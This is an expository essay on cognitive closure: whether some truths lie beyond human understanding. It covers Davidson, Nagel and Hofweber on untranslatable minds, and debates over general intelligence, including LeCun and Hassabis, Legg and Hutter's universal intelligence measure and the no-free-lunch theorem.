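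The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that anyone who can formulate a problem must be able to formulate its solution, because understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers. This is plausible for a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is life on Mars, but much less plausible for questions that begin with "why" or "how". A child can ask why the sky is blue without knowing that air scatters light. The child can learn this later, but does not get the concept of scattering from understanding the question.

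In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, Demircioglu points out that asking a question about something requires little knowledge of it. A person who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" has asked about space-time, and may know almost nothing else about it. Demircioglu therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that people can understand questions about any property, but it does not follow that they can grasp the answers.

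Kriegel mentions two questions whose answers may be out of reach. The first is what it is like to be a bat. Most people find this question clear enough, though Dennett would deny that its answer is beyond us in principle. The second is how knowledge is possible, a philosophical question that Barry Stroud thought people can understand but, by their nature, can never answer. Kriegel says that we cannot presume an evolved mind to be free of every kind of unavoidable ignorance, so he seems to be attacking a narrower claim than closure in general.

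These examples are open to dispute, but Demircioglu's argument does not depend on them. Dennett and Kriegel claim that understanding a question guarantees that we can understand its answer, but they have not shown this. Language still gives people an enormous advantage over dogs, since a teacher can use it to introduce ideas that the learner has never had.

### Different ways of representing the same thing

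Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, defends a much weaker position than Deutsch's. He accepts that biology limits how people can represent the world, and that some things may turn out to be beyond their understanding. He denies only that these limits imply that such things exist.

Vlerick's argument depends on the difference between a representation and the thing it represents. English, French and Dutch speakers use different sentences to say that a cat is on a mat, but they are describing the same cat. He imagines two creatures that represent points in space differently. One gives each point two coordinates. The other divides space into frames, then divides the relevant frame into smaller frames, and so on. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can pick out the same points.

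In a simple version, the second creature cuts a square into quarters. The point with coordinates (0.3, 0.7) lies in the upper left quarter, then in the lower right quarter of that, and so on. Each step halves the width of the frame, so after ten steps it is less than a thousandth as wide as the square. Because the second creature can keep dividing, it can locate a point as precisely as the creature with coordinates.

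Vlerick thinks that people who infer closure from the structure of the mind tacitly assume that each fact has only one correct representation, which mirrors it. He prefers the philosopher Alvin Goldman's comparison, in which true representations fit the world as clothes fit a body. Many styles of clothing can fit the same person, though not every garment does.

This shows that Fodor's conclusion does not follow merely from the fact that minds have structure. But the two creatures do equally well only because Vlerick has given them methods that can both reach every point. A creature whose coordinates had to be whole numbers would miss most of the square. The example leaves open whether human ways of thinking are like those of the first two creatures or the third.

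Referring to something may also take very little understanding. People can talk about elms, for example, while relying on botanists to tell them from beeches. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, describes someone who believes on general grounds that the tallest man in the world is over eight feet tall, but has never met him and knows nothing else about him. McGinn can likewise refer to P as the property that explains consciousness, even though he thinks no human will ever grasp it.

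### Having a true theory and grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of failure. People are representationally closed to something if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they could never get an intuitive grasp of it. People may therefore be in any of four situations:

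- They have a true theory and find it intuitive.
- They have a true theory, but it never makes intuitive sense to them.
- They have a false theory that makes perfect sense to them, as Ptolemy's astronomy did to people who thought the Sun went round the Earth.
- They cannot find the true theory, and would not grasp it if someone gave it to them.

McGinn concludes that people will never have the true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry object that his evidence is mostly that the subject baffles us, which would also be the case if we had a true theory but found it baffling. They complain that he hardly mentions neurons or brain research. They also note that he accepts that people have access to modern physics, however strange it seems, so he cannot treat strangeness as a sign that a theory is beyond human reach.

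That is a good objection to McGinn's appeals to bewilderment. It is less effective against his claim that neither introspection nor perception can supply the concept people need, because that claim is about where concepts come from rather than how people feel. Boudry and colleagues trace some of the confusion to McGinn's original definition of closure, which treats failing to grasp a property and failing to understand a theory as much the same.

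However, Vlerick and Boudry's own distinction is also too coarse. They first say that representational understanding requires a coherent network of beliefs that fits the facts. Later, they suggest that physicists who can use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles accurately have access to the quantum world, even if they never grasp the theory, but a computer can use the equation too. Understanding why a theory's conclusions hold is a third possibility, between making correct predictions and having an intuitive feel for the theory.

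### What physicists grasp about quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller things, is the best test of these distinctions. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on it, said that nobody understands it. Boudry, Vlerick and the physicist Taner Edis examined the case and find it odd that mysterians have not cited it as an example.

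In classical physics, a ball has a definite position and speed, which anyone can picture. Quantum mechanics usually describes a particle by a state that combines several possible results of a measurement, and it predicts only how probable each result is. The state gives each result an amplitude, a complex number that we can think of as an arrow with a length and a direction. The square of the arrow's length is the probability of that result.

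Suppose that a physicist fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits, and a detector stands at some point behind it. With only the left slit open, the detector clicks with probability p, and with only the right slit open it also clicks with probability p. Common sense suggests that opening both slits should give 2p. But in quantum mechanics the arrows add first, and squaring comes afterwards. If the angle between the two arrows is φ, the probability is

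p + p + 2p cos φ = 2p(1 + cos φ)

The result is 4p where the arrows point the same way, and zero where they point in opposite directions and cancel. Opening a second slit can therefore stop electrons from arriving at a place they used to reach.

Nobody has an everyday intuition for how electrons interfere when they pass through two slits, because ordinary probabilities never cancel. But a physicist can understand it by any reasonable standard, because she can see why the electrons avoid certain places, work out where those places will be, and say how the places would shift if the slits were closer together.

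Physicists also recognise familiar patterns in the mathematics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that a particle's position and momentum cannot both be sharply defined. Boudry and colleagues explain that this is really a fact about waves. Any wave that is confined to a short stretch of space must be a mixture of many wavelengths. If Δx is the spread in position and Δk is the spread in wavenumber, which measures how tightly the waves are packed, then Δx Δk is at least ½. In quantum mechanics, momentum is ħk, where ħ is a constant of nature, so multiplying both sides by ħ gives

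Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2

Someone who already understands sound or water waves can see why this holds, given that particles behave like waves.

Comparisons of this kind can build on one another. Ernest Rutherford likened the atom to the solar system, which was itself once a strange idea. Newton made orbits easier to understand by imagining a cannon on a mountain that fires a ball so fast that it falls right round the Earth. Students learn Rutherford's model, find out where it fails, and move on to better ones. With practice they develop a feel for the subject. A beginner has to trust the mathematics even for trivial results, but an expert can often make a rough estimate quickly, or tell that an answer is wrong before finding the mistake. An expert with this feel may still be unable to picture a quantum state, and Boudry and colleagues accept that even experienced physicists may never have a complete intuitive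 grasp.

They also admit that physicists disagree about what a quantum state is. Some prefer to replace the amplitudes with Wigner functions, which look like ordinary probability distributions but can be negative, and this leaves all the predictions unchanged. So physicists understand how the theory's results follow from its principles, but they disagree about what kind of world would obey those principles.

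Deutsch finds this inadequate because he thinks the main purpose of science is understanding rather than prediction. He believes the missing explanation is the many-worlds interpretation, in which an electron that seems to take one path takes every path the theory allows, in different universes. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the journalist John Horgan replies that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense, and that very few find many worlds convincing. He asks whether something is really an explanation if almost nobody else finds it compelling.

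An explanation can be correct even if many people find it unconvincing, as they once found the idea that the Earth moves. But Horgan's objection is a bigger problem for Deutsch than for Vlerick and Boudry, who would be content with an accurate theory that physicists never made sense of. Deutsch would have to count that as a failure of understanding, so he needs many worlds, or some other explanation, to be both true and something humans can understand.

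### Whether tools help people understand

A mysterian can make much the same objection to every tool that optimists recommend. Computers, notation and large research teams let people calculate more, but that doesn't help someone who lacks the right concept. Vlerick expects McGinn to answer him this way, since no computer, however powerful, will simply print out the solution to the mind-body problem.

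Vlerick replies that tools can also change how people think. Kant argued that people can only conceive of space and time as separate and absolute. Einstein used mathematics and earlier physics to replace that conception. Students who learn relativity can see why moving clocks run slow, so the theory gives them understanding as well as a way of calculating. Before Einstein, someone could have used Kant's argument to claim that relativity was unthinkable, and the case would have looked quite strong.

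The example shows that tools can do more than speed up calculation, but not that they can supply every missing concept. Notation helped Einstein only because he had the kind of mind that could learn from it.

Cooperation raises a similar doubt. Probably no single physicist understands everything involved in the 2012 discovery of a particle called the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community understands it collectively. That seems right if some people grasp how the parts fit together and rely on colleagues for the details. If nobody could do that, the community would have a reliable result that nobody understood.

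Boudry and colleagues also draw encouragement from history. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill, or that solid objects are mostly empty space, and they have since grown used to all three ideas. Perhaps quantum mechanics will come to seem natural too. But the historical record contains only ideas that somebody managed to think of. Truths that nobody could grasp would not appear in it as failures, so we would expect a long list of successes whether or not such truths exist.

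Boudry and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with the mysterians. To show that people will never understand consciousness, McGinn would have to show that no possible combination of tools could help, including tools nobody has invented. They add that he would need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that human minds cannot grasp it, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it is a mystery. This is a strong objection to the claim that a particular truth is permanently out of reach. But Deutsch faces an equally heavy burden, because he claims that some combination of tools and knowledge will work for every truth that has an explanation, and nobody can examine every such truth either.

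## The view that an untranslatable mind makes no sense

Mysterians and their critics disagree about whether another mind could have concepts that people can never acquire, but most assume the idea makes sense. The philosopher Donald Davidson was much more doubtful. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he argued that nobody could be in a position to judge that another creature's concepts were radically different from their own. He was attacking conceptual relativism, the doctrine that cultures or periods organise the world with different systems of concepts, so that what is real in one system may not be real in another. If his argument works, it also applies to aliens.

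### Davidson's argument

Davidson begins by tying concepts to language. Speakers of English and French can share one system of concepts, or conceptual scheme, because people can translate between the two languages. Two creatures have different schemes only if translation between their languages fails. This replaces a vague question about minds with a more definite one about translation.

Davidson first considers a complete failure, in which no significant part of one language can be translated into the other. A quick argument against this is that any evidence that we cannot interpret a creature's behavior is also evidence that it is not speaking. Davidson believes this, but he admits that merely asserting it would make "translatable into a familiar language" part of the definition of a language, so he looks for reasons to support it.

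One reason for this view is that speech depends on beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present herself as believing it. Davidson thinks we could hardly attribute such a specific belief to a creature unless we could translate its words. Suppose some aliens hum at one another in changing patterns. To show that a particular hum is an assertion, we would need some idea of what it asserts.

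An interpreter would not help us identify a language we cannot translate. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. They might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

He also argues that there is no other good test of what counts as a language. Some philosophers have suggested that a language is whatever organises the world, or whatever fits experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and we can only say what things a language arranges by using our own concepts. A language for sorting events like losing a button or stubbing a toe would have to be very like ours. A theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme that fits experience would have to be largely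 true but impossible to translate.

Davidson thinks that we do not understand this description either, because we have no idea of truth in a foreign language that is independent of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to imply a statement like this for each of its sentences:

"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The last three words translate the German sentence. If we cannot translate Plutonian, we cannot write such a statement for any Plutonian sentence.

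This is the weakest part of the argument. Tarski's requirement is a condition on stating in English when a foreign sentence is true. It does not follow that the sentence needs an English translation to be true. Plutonians could write a theory of truth for their language in a richer version of Plutonian. Similarly, the humming aliens might be talking even if we could never show it.

Davidson then turns to languages we can translate only in part. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. She may have misjudged the position of the mast, or she may use "yawl" to mean a ketch. If she has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. But we can work this out only by assuming that she agrees with us about almost everything else, such as that there is a boat and that it has masts. Davidson calls this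 assumption charity. He thinks we have no choice about making it, because we cannot interpret a speaker well enough to find any mistakes until we count her as right about most things.

We can therefore make sense of differences only against a background of agreement, and we have no general principle for deciding whether a given difference lies in someone's concepts or in her beliefs. Davidson does not conclude that all speakers share one scheme because, he says, if we cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either.

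Davidson's account of interpretation is plausible, but it leaves room for a mind that shares most human concepts and also has some that people could never acquire. He accepts that we can understand a breakdown in translation if it is local enough.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replied with an example of this kind. He regards Davidson as an idealist, someone whose view makes reality depend on minds. Nagel rejects the claim, as formulated in *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, that if something exists, then one of us could conceive that it exists. "One of us" means anyone whose mental abilities are not much greater or smaller than Nagel's own.

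Nagel points out that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand the general theory of relativity. He imagines a whole species like this. We could translate their language into part of ours, but they could not translate all of ours into theirs. If they were the only thinkers in the universe, space-time would still be curved, though nobody could conceive of it. Nagel then imagines higher beings who are to us as we are to this species, and who could correctly say that we cannot conceive of certain things. He argues that those things would still exist even if the higher beings did not.

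The example counts against the step where Davidson ties truth to translation into a language we know. If a philosopher among the nine-year-olds took that step, she would conclude that she could make no sense of physicists saying true things that she could not translate, yet physicists do say such things. The example does not affect Davidson's argument about complete failure of translation, since the nine-year-olds and the adults can talk to each other about most things. Davidson also says in passing that he will neglect asymmetries, cases in which translation works in only one direction, and the nine-year-olds are such a case.

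A Davidsonian could accept the example. The nine-year-olds share so much with adults that translation fails only in places, and Davidson denied only that we could recognise radically different concepts. This reply is consistent, but it no longer counts against the mysterians, because their argument does not require a mind wholly unlike ours.

A more ambitious answer is that Nagel tacitly assumes the picture Davidson rejected. Borgoni and Pedroso explain in *Is Nagel Davidsonible?* that Nagel thinks of the world as free of points of view but accessible from many of them. To a Davidsonian, this is the division between a conceptual scheme and the raw content it organises. That may be a fair complaint about Nagel's philosophy as a whole, but the example requires only the familiar fact that some people cannot learn what others know.

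A Davidsonian might also say that a language can grow, as the language of real nine-year-olds does. Nagel rules this out by imagining people whose mental age stays at nine. Hernández Iglesias argues in *Esquemas y rudimentos* that growth is itself a problem for Davidson, because the principle that all languages can be translated into one another conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve. For example, nobody could translate a physics textbook into a toddler's language.

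Nagel's step up to the higher beings is harder to defend. We can say what the nine-year-olds are missing because we understand relativity, but we cannot say what the higher beings understand, so it is not obvious that we are imagining anything definite. Nagel answers that one of the nine-year-olds could wonder whether the world contains things that nobody like him could ever conceive. He would be right, even though he could not give an example. So the thought makes sense when the nine-year-old has it, and presumably it makes sense when we have it too, though that does not show that it is true of us.

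### Counting descriptions

There is also a mathematical argument that some truths must go unstated, which works without an example of such a truth. It compares the number of descriptions in a language with the number of properties to describe.

A traffic light with three states, red, amber and green, is enough to show how it works. Suppose that a property is any way of dividing the states into those that have it and those that lack it. There are two choices for each state, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 properties:

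- no state has it
- only red, only amber, or only green has it
- red and amber, red and green, or amber and green have it
- all three states have it

We can describe each property with three digits, writing 1 for a state that has it and 0 for a state that lacks it, so 101 means red and green. Shorter descriptions would not be enough, because there are eight properties and only six shorter strings: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. In general, N states have 2^N properties, but only 2^N − 2 strings have fewer than N digits.

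The number of properties grows extremely fast. A row of 23 on-off switches has 2^23 settings, or about 8.4 million. Those settings have 2 to the power of about 8.4 million properties, a number with about 2.5 million digits. Dennett's Library of Babel contains 10^2,000,000 books, so if each book described one property, the library would cover fewer than one in 10^525,000 of the properties.

Yet nobody would say that 23 switches are beyond human understanding. For any property of the switches, a file of about a megabyte can list which settings have it. Most of these lists have no pattern, so there is nothing to understand about the property beyond the list itself. When the number of states is finite, the limit is soft, because a long enough description can specify any property.

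With infinitely many things to describe, some properties have no finite description at all. We can put all the finite descriptions in a language into a single list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Every description has a numbered place in this list. In 1891, Georg Cantor showed that no such list could include every property of the whole numbers. Suppose that the list of properties begins like this:

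| Property | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | no | yes | no | yes |
| Prime | no | yes | yes | no |
| Greater than 5 | no | no | no | no |
| Square | yes | no | no | yes |

The entries on the diagonal are no, yes, no, yes. If we reverse them, we get the start of a new property, which 1 and 3 have and 2 and 4 lack. It differs from "even" at 1, from "prime" at 2, and, no matter how the list continues, from the nth property at the number n, so it is not on the list.

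For each property, there is a truth about whether the number 7 has it. There are more of these truths than there are finite sentences, so no being with a finite alphabet and finite sentences can state them all.

But this does not show that another mind could grasp what people cannot. An alien that spoke in finite sentences would also have only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers. It might describe properties that people can't, but the argument gives no reason to think so. The dog comparison needs truths like those of calculus, which a teacher can state and explain in an ordinary book, but no finite book could define a property that has no finite description.

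The new property is also easy to understand, even though it is missing from the list. A number n has the property if it lacks the nth property on the list. This definition cannot belong to the language whose descriptions are on the list, or the property would be on the list too. It belongs to a richer language, which people use to talk about the first one. So people who extend a language may easily grasp a truth that the original language could not state.

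*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to the internal states of language models, though it says that only experiments can show which properties a model uses.

### Hofweber on ineffable facts

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Hofweber (2018) treats the counting argument as one of several reasons to believe in ineffable facts. He calls a fact ineffable if people could not represent it in thought or language even with unlimited time and memory, so a truth that is merely too long to follow does not count.

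Hofweber suggests a test for whether a fact is ineffable in the important sense. Suppose an alien knows the fact and has mastered our language. If the fact is ineffable in that sense, the alien still cannot tell us. If we only lack a way to refer to some distant object, the alien can give us its name for the object.

Hofweber thinks a missing sentence structure would be more serious. Many sentences say that a thing has a property, but "the bridge fell because the river rose" uses "because" to link two whole sentences, and it is not clear how to state the same fact by saying that something has a property. Some facts may require another structure that human minds do not have, and the alien could not supply it by teaching us names.

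Hofweber thinks, because of how people talk about facts, that it is probably wrong to picture them as existing independently of us. If that picture were right, he thinks we should expect some facts to be beyond us, as others are beyond simpler animals.

Most philosophers think that in "Sharon believes that grass is green", the words "that grass is green" refer to a thing, called a proposition. Hofweber thinks these words specify what Sharon believes without referring to anything. We can also use the word "something" without referring to a thing. If a girl wants a unicorn, she wants something, although there are no unicorns. Here "she wants something" amounts to a long list joined by "or": she wants a unicorn, or she wants a pony, and so on.

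Hofweber argues that general claims about facts work in the same way. "Some fact is ineffable" then means that it is ineffable that grass is green, or ineffable that snow is white, and so on for every sentence of our language. Each of these claims is false, because we express the fact when we state the claim. Hofweber concludes that no fact is ineffable, and that no creatures could stand to us as we stand to simpler animals. Aliens could have better spaceships, but they could not represent any facts that people cannot.

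To answer the counting argument, he lets a word like "it" stand for any object, named or not. The sentence "it is a real number" can then be about any real number, even though there are more real numbers than names. This is reasonable, because the alien could name any of these objects for us, and the counting argument does not show that we lack a sentence structure.

Hofweber reaches much the same conclusion as Davidson, but from how people talk about facts rather than from a theory of translation. He says that whether he is right about this is largely an empirical question about language. He also accepts the label "idealist", which Nagel used as a criticism. He thinks the range of possible facts depends on human minds, but that which of them obtain generally does not. Hofweber (2023), in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, defends this view at book length. He argues for a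 harmony between thought and reality in which human minds constrain the totality of facts but do not construct it, and things such as electrons are completely independent of us. Eklund (2025), in *Thomas Hofweber, Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, calls the book original and exciting, and notes that it relies mainly on a linguistic argument and spends much of its length defending that strategy.

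In *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth*, Trueman (2020) agrees with Hofweber that "that grass is green" does not refer to a thing, but denies that idealism follows. "Some fact is ineffable" could also mean that there is a way for the world to be that human thought cannot represent. On this reading, the claim does not amount to a list of English sentences, so it is not automatically false.

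Hofweber objects to this kind of reading. "Something is annoying Simon" seems to follow equally from "Daniel is annoying Simon" and from "that he hasn't eaten yet is annoying Simon", but Trueman has to give "something" a different meaning in each case. Trueman replies that Hofweber has a similar problem. In "Daniel is annoying Simon", being annoying is a property of Daniel, but if "that he hasn't eaten yet" refers to nothing, there is nothing in the other sentence for it to be a property of.

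Trueman also argues that Hofweber's reading has an implausible result. Nobody could have stated quantum mechanics in any language spoken a thousand years ago, and the physics of the 31st century will probably be just as far beyond present-day English. On Hofweber's reading, English can already express every fact, including whatever physicists discover by then. Trueman imagines that we listen to these future physicists and can translate their remarks about the weather, but not their technical conversation. They wait for evidence before asserting the technical sentences, and they combine them with sentences we can translate to draw conclusions, so it would be strange to insist they were talking nonsense.

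This is also a good answer to Davidson's claim about evidence, at least when translation fails only in part. The physicists' use of their technical sentences would be evidence that the sentences meant something, even if nobody could translate them.

Hofweber's argument would have worked just as well in eleventh-century Latin, and it would have shown that Latin could already express every fact about quantum mechanics. He could reply that Latin speakers could have learned the new concepts, as their descendants did. But then his conclusion depends on what people can learn, and mysterians doubt that people can learn every concept.

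## What cognitive limits imply for general intelligence and superintelligence

If people cannot learn every concept, it is doubtful whether we should call human intelligence general. This matters to computer scientists because many hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and most definitions of AGI use humans as the model. General intelligence is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, but researchers disagree about how wide the range has to be.

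### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him complaining that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He said that people think of themselves as general, but that this is "simply an illusion".

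LeCun's main example was chess, where a good player has to look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player means considering some 810,000 lines of play. People lack the speed and memory that computers have for this, so in his words, "We suck." He added that robots still cannot do what any cat can, although computers mastered physics and calculus decades ago.

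LeCun had held this view for years. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called "AGI" a misnomer and said that Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. He gave a more extreme example in 2019, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cuts them and fits a device that reconnects them in a fixed, scrambled order. The device loses no information, but LeCun is sure the patient would never see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy, because the brain's wiring is suited to fibres in their normal order.

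This is a plausible prediction, not an experimental result, and it concerns seeing rather than understanding. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. With enough images, a computer could use this to work out which fibres belong next to each other and undo the scrambling, and an engineer could understand how it did so.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. As for chess, he thought it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and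 the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), a blog post that also answers LeCun, similarly distinguishes being competent at every possible task from being able to become competent in new areas by learning.

LeCun and Hassabis were mostly talking about different things. LeCun meant how well people perform with the brains and time they have, and Hassabis meant what they could learn without those restrictions. Neither is quite the same as what people can understand. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, loses to a program because he cannot examine as many lines of play, yet he and the programmers can understand why looking further ahead wins games. Conversely, software was finding derivatives long before anyone suggested that it understood what a derivative is.

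### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three colleagues set out the case more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning a journey, recognising objects and thinking about abstract ideas. The other is that people can specialise in whatever they like, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because anyone who defines generality by the tasks people can do will find that people are general.

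They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays much better. Many animals also do things that people cannot do well, such as navigating by echoes. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

Like Hofweber's thinking integers, this would explain why people felt general even if they were not, but it is not evidence that they have such blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues' examples are limits that everybody can see. Chess players know that computers beat them, and biologists discovered that bats use echoes.

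Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of AGI. Such a system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect the best systems to be specialists, and say that different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

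They prefer this goal because they think every popular definition of AGI is impossible to achieve, inconsistent or impossible to test. Matching a well-educated adult, for example, is an inconsistent goal if the adult's intelligence is not general. OpenAI's definition, which requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is impossible to test because a tester would have to keep up with a growing list of jobs.

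Their own definition has some of the same problems. It also covers a long list of tasks, because it requires outperforming people at anything they can do, and the speed of learning depends on which skills are tested. A machine might learn a language in an hour and never learn to fold a shirt. They leave open what makes a task useful. They also admit that one system could match the specialists if it had specialised parts, in which case the same AI could predict how proteins fold and fold laundry. Some AI models already have such parts and send each query to a different subset of their parameters.

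A commentator in Machine Learning Times doubts that a new buzzword will end the industry's hype, particularly one that contains both "superhuman" and "intelligence", but praises the word "adaptable" because researchers can measure adaptability. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also makes adaptation central, but treats it as a stage on the way to general intelligence rather than a replacement for it. The paper defines a system as adaptive if it can reconfigure itself for a new problem without human help. By this definition, a very large model that takes on many roles when prompted could be general without being adaptive.

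Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Hassabis. They deny confusing general and universal intelligence, and say that people have neither. They argue that even if the brain is approximately a universal computer, which they consider far from obvious, limited time, memory and attention let people handle only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems. This is true, but Hassabis had already said that he was speaking of what is possible in theory. Their argument also leaves out the assisted mind, which has notebooks, computers and colleagues.

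### Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence

"Universal intelligence" comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In 2007, they proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments. An environment here is a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It might be a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated city. The measure is

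Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where

- π is the agent, meaning whatever rule it uses to choose its next action from what has happened so far
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence
- μ is an environment, and Σ means that we add up the results for every computable environment in which the total reward never exceeds 1
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal computer
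- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, between 0 and 1

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If there were only two environments, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 10-bit program, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that earned 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one would score 0.1, while an agent with the reverse results would score about 0.0008.

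Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. The measure also depends on the choice of universal computer, since an environment that takes a short program in one language may take a long one in another. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any preference can look like a preference for simplicity in a suitably chosen language.

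Goldfeder and colleagues object that strong performance across so many environments is impossible, because an agent that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. However, Legg and Hutter do not weight the environments equally. Their weights add up to a finite total, so a finite number of environments accounts for 99 per cent of it. That number may still be enormous, and a short program can produce a very difficult environment. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, and an agent such as a person or a dog can have a score on it without coming near the top.

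V counts only rewards, so those scores would not measure what either of them understands. An agent that followed a huge table of memorised moves would score the same as one that knew why those moves worked.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert, the physicist who argues for human limits, proved with William Macready in 1997. Roughly, all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. A similar result holds for methods of learning from examples.

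A forager finds two kinds of berry, blue and white, each of which is either safe or poisonous. She tests the blue berry and has to guess about the white one. She could guess that it is the same as the blue berry or the opposite.

| Blue | White | Guess "same" | Guess "opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
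| poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in two of the four cases, and more tests would not help. Suppose there are n kinds of berry, each with k possible answers, and the forager has tested m kinds. There are k^(n − m) ways to assign answers to the rest, and exactly k^(n − m − 1) of them give a particular untested berry any particular answer. Her chance of guessing that berry correctly is therefore 1 in k, whatever m is.

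Ebtekar and colleagues give a larger example. A function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we have to guess what it maps 0 to. Most people would guess 0, although about 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples and the same number of them give each of the 19 possible answers.

The usual reply is that the theorem counts every problem equally, whereas the universe has particular laws, which make some problems much more common than others. The AI researcher François Chollet made this point in 2019, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. If similar berries are alike nine times out of ten, the forager who guesses "same" will be right that often. Max Tegmark and his colleagues argued in 2017 that neural networks succeed for a similar reason. Certain simple patterns are common in physics, such as nearby things affecting each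 other most, and neural networks are good at learning them.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that learning works, but they do not think its past success can justify it. Even if simple rules solved a thousand problems, predicting whether they will solve the next one is another learning task, so the theorem applies to that too. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, we can learn nothing about the next one from the first thousand. This is David Hume's problem of induction. A learner must therefore start with some preference among the possibilities that does not come from its data.

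A learner can favor some patterns over others without being a narrow specialist. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an ideal predictor that considers every program and gives more weight to the short ones, where "short" depends on what information the predictor already has. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code already contains extra information about the data. Nobody could build the ideal predictor, because it would require unlimited computation. But it can learn any pattern that a computer can produce, even though it favors some patterns.

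The theorem is therefore a poor reason for calling people specialised. If all possible problems count equally, Carlsen does no better than a dog or random guessing. The theorem would make every conceivable mind equally specialised, including the superhuman adaptable one.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms. If so, he says, the AI systems of 2020 might together already outperform any individual human on average across all possible problems. But the AI would need a way to choose the right algorithm for a new problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues' argument applies to that choice too.

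### Counting the functions of ten bits

Goldfeder and colleagues also use a counting argument to support their remark about a tiny sliver of problems. They say that the space of possible functions is unimaginably vast and that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of it.

Ten bits have 2^10 = 1,024 settings. As with the properties of the traffic light, each setting doubles the number of yes-or-no functions, so there are 2^1024 of them, about 1.8 × 10^308. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

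As with the row of switches, a person can still represent any one of them, this time as a 32-by-32 grid of answers on squared paper. But no person or computer could write down all of them.

In LeCun's example of an optic nerve with a million fibres, the list of answers for a single function would have about 10^301,030 entries. No physical mind, human or otherwise, could store that list unless the function had a pattern that allowed a shorter description, and most functions have none. The count therefore does not show that people have blind spots that a better mind would lack.

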